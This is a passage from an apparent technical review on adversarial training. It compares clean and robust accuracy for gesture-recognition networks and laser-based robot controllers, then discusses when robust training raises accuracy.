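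The second task was recognising three hand gestures, with about 2,000 images for fine-tuning. Lechner and colleagues measured clean accuracy on a separately recorded test set and robust accuracy on validation images at 8/255, so the second can exceed the first:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Normal | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
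| ResNet101 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| ViT-Small | Normal | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Normal | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 1/255 | 89.9% | 35.3% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, 8/255 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial with AWP, 8/255 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The ResNet101 has probably learned to predict the same gesture for every image. The "idle" gesture makes up 41% of the test images and 45% of the original data, so always predicting it would give nearly the same two figures. Such a network is robust but useless, like the constant rule in Zhang and colleagues' example.

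Some robust training raised ViT-Large's clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points, but the five runs in each setting varied by about as much. A much smaller network, a normally trained ViT-Small, was still the most accurate of all. Training at a perturbation size of 8/255 collapsed without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) but worked with it, which suggests that the collapse was caused by the training method and not by a limit in the data.

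Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to clean accuracy still outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. However, the network in the last row of the table suggests that robust training can still be worthwhile in some cases. It is 5 points less accurate on clean images than the best normally trained network but 89 points more accurate under attack. With these accuracies, it would make fewer errors overall if an attacker perturbed more than about 6% of the images. Its accuracy under attack was measured with I-FGSM, a simple gradient attack, and might be lower against a stronger one.

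In the third task, a controller chose one of seven movements from laser distance readings. Training had to guarantee that it never drove forward into an obstacle, under three increasingly strict definitions of an obstacle. For the widest network, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 78.7%, 78.5% and 53.9% under the three definitions, respectively. The earlier study suggested that a robot needs at least 80% accuracy. Three of the seven movements go forward, and all seven are equally common in the data, so a controller that never drove forward could reach at most 57%. Under the strictest definition, every network scored between 51% and 54%, so these controllers may have become safe mainly by not driving forward at all.

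### Conditions behind the gains

Gains in accuracy are common at small perturbation radii, but they also occur at larger ones. EfficientNet-B0 improves at 1/255 and gets worse at 4/255, yet transfer to CIFAR-10 works best at a radius that lowers ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. A shortage of labelled data doesn't explain the gains in general, since AdvProp raises accuracy with more than a million labelled images, and most of the gesture networks lost accuracy with only 2,000. Separate normalisation statistics don't explain them either, because they are specific to AdvProp and its largest networks do almost as well without them.

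When test data differ from the training data, robust training helps if the change removes details that a normal network relies on, as enlarging small CIFAR images does. Under other changes it can lower accuracy, as adversarial training did for the driving networks in autumn and at night.

Where the gains are clearest, the final network also doesn't have to keep its prediction constant around real test inputs. AdvProp classifies with layers that received only clean images. Salman and colleagues trained the last layer, or the whole network, on clean images from the new task. FreeLB does require stable predictions, but mostly on embeddings that no actual text produces. In these cases, perturbed inputs influence which features a network learns without forcing it to give up every fragile feature. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits the clean accuracy of classifiers that withstand attacks,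 so it doesn't rule out these gains.
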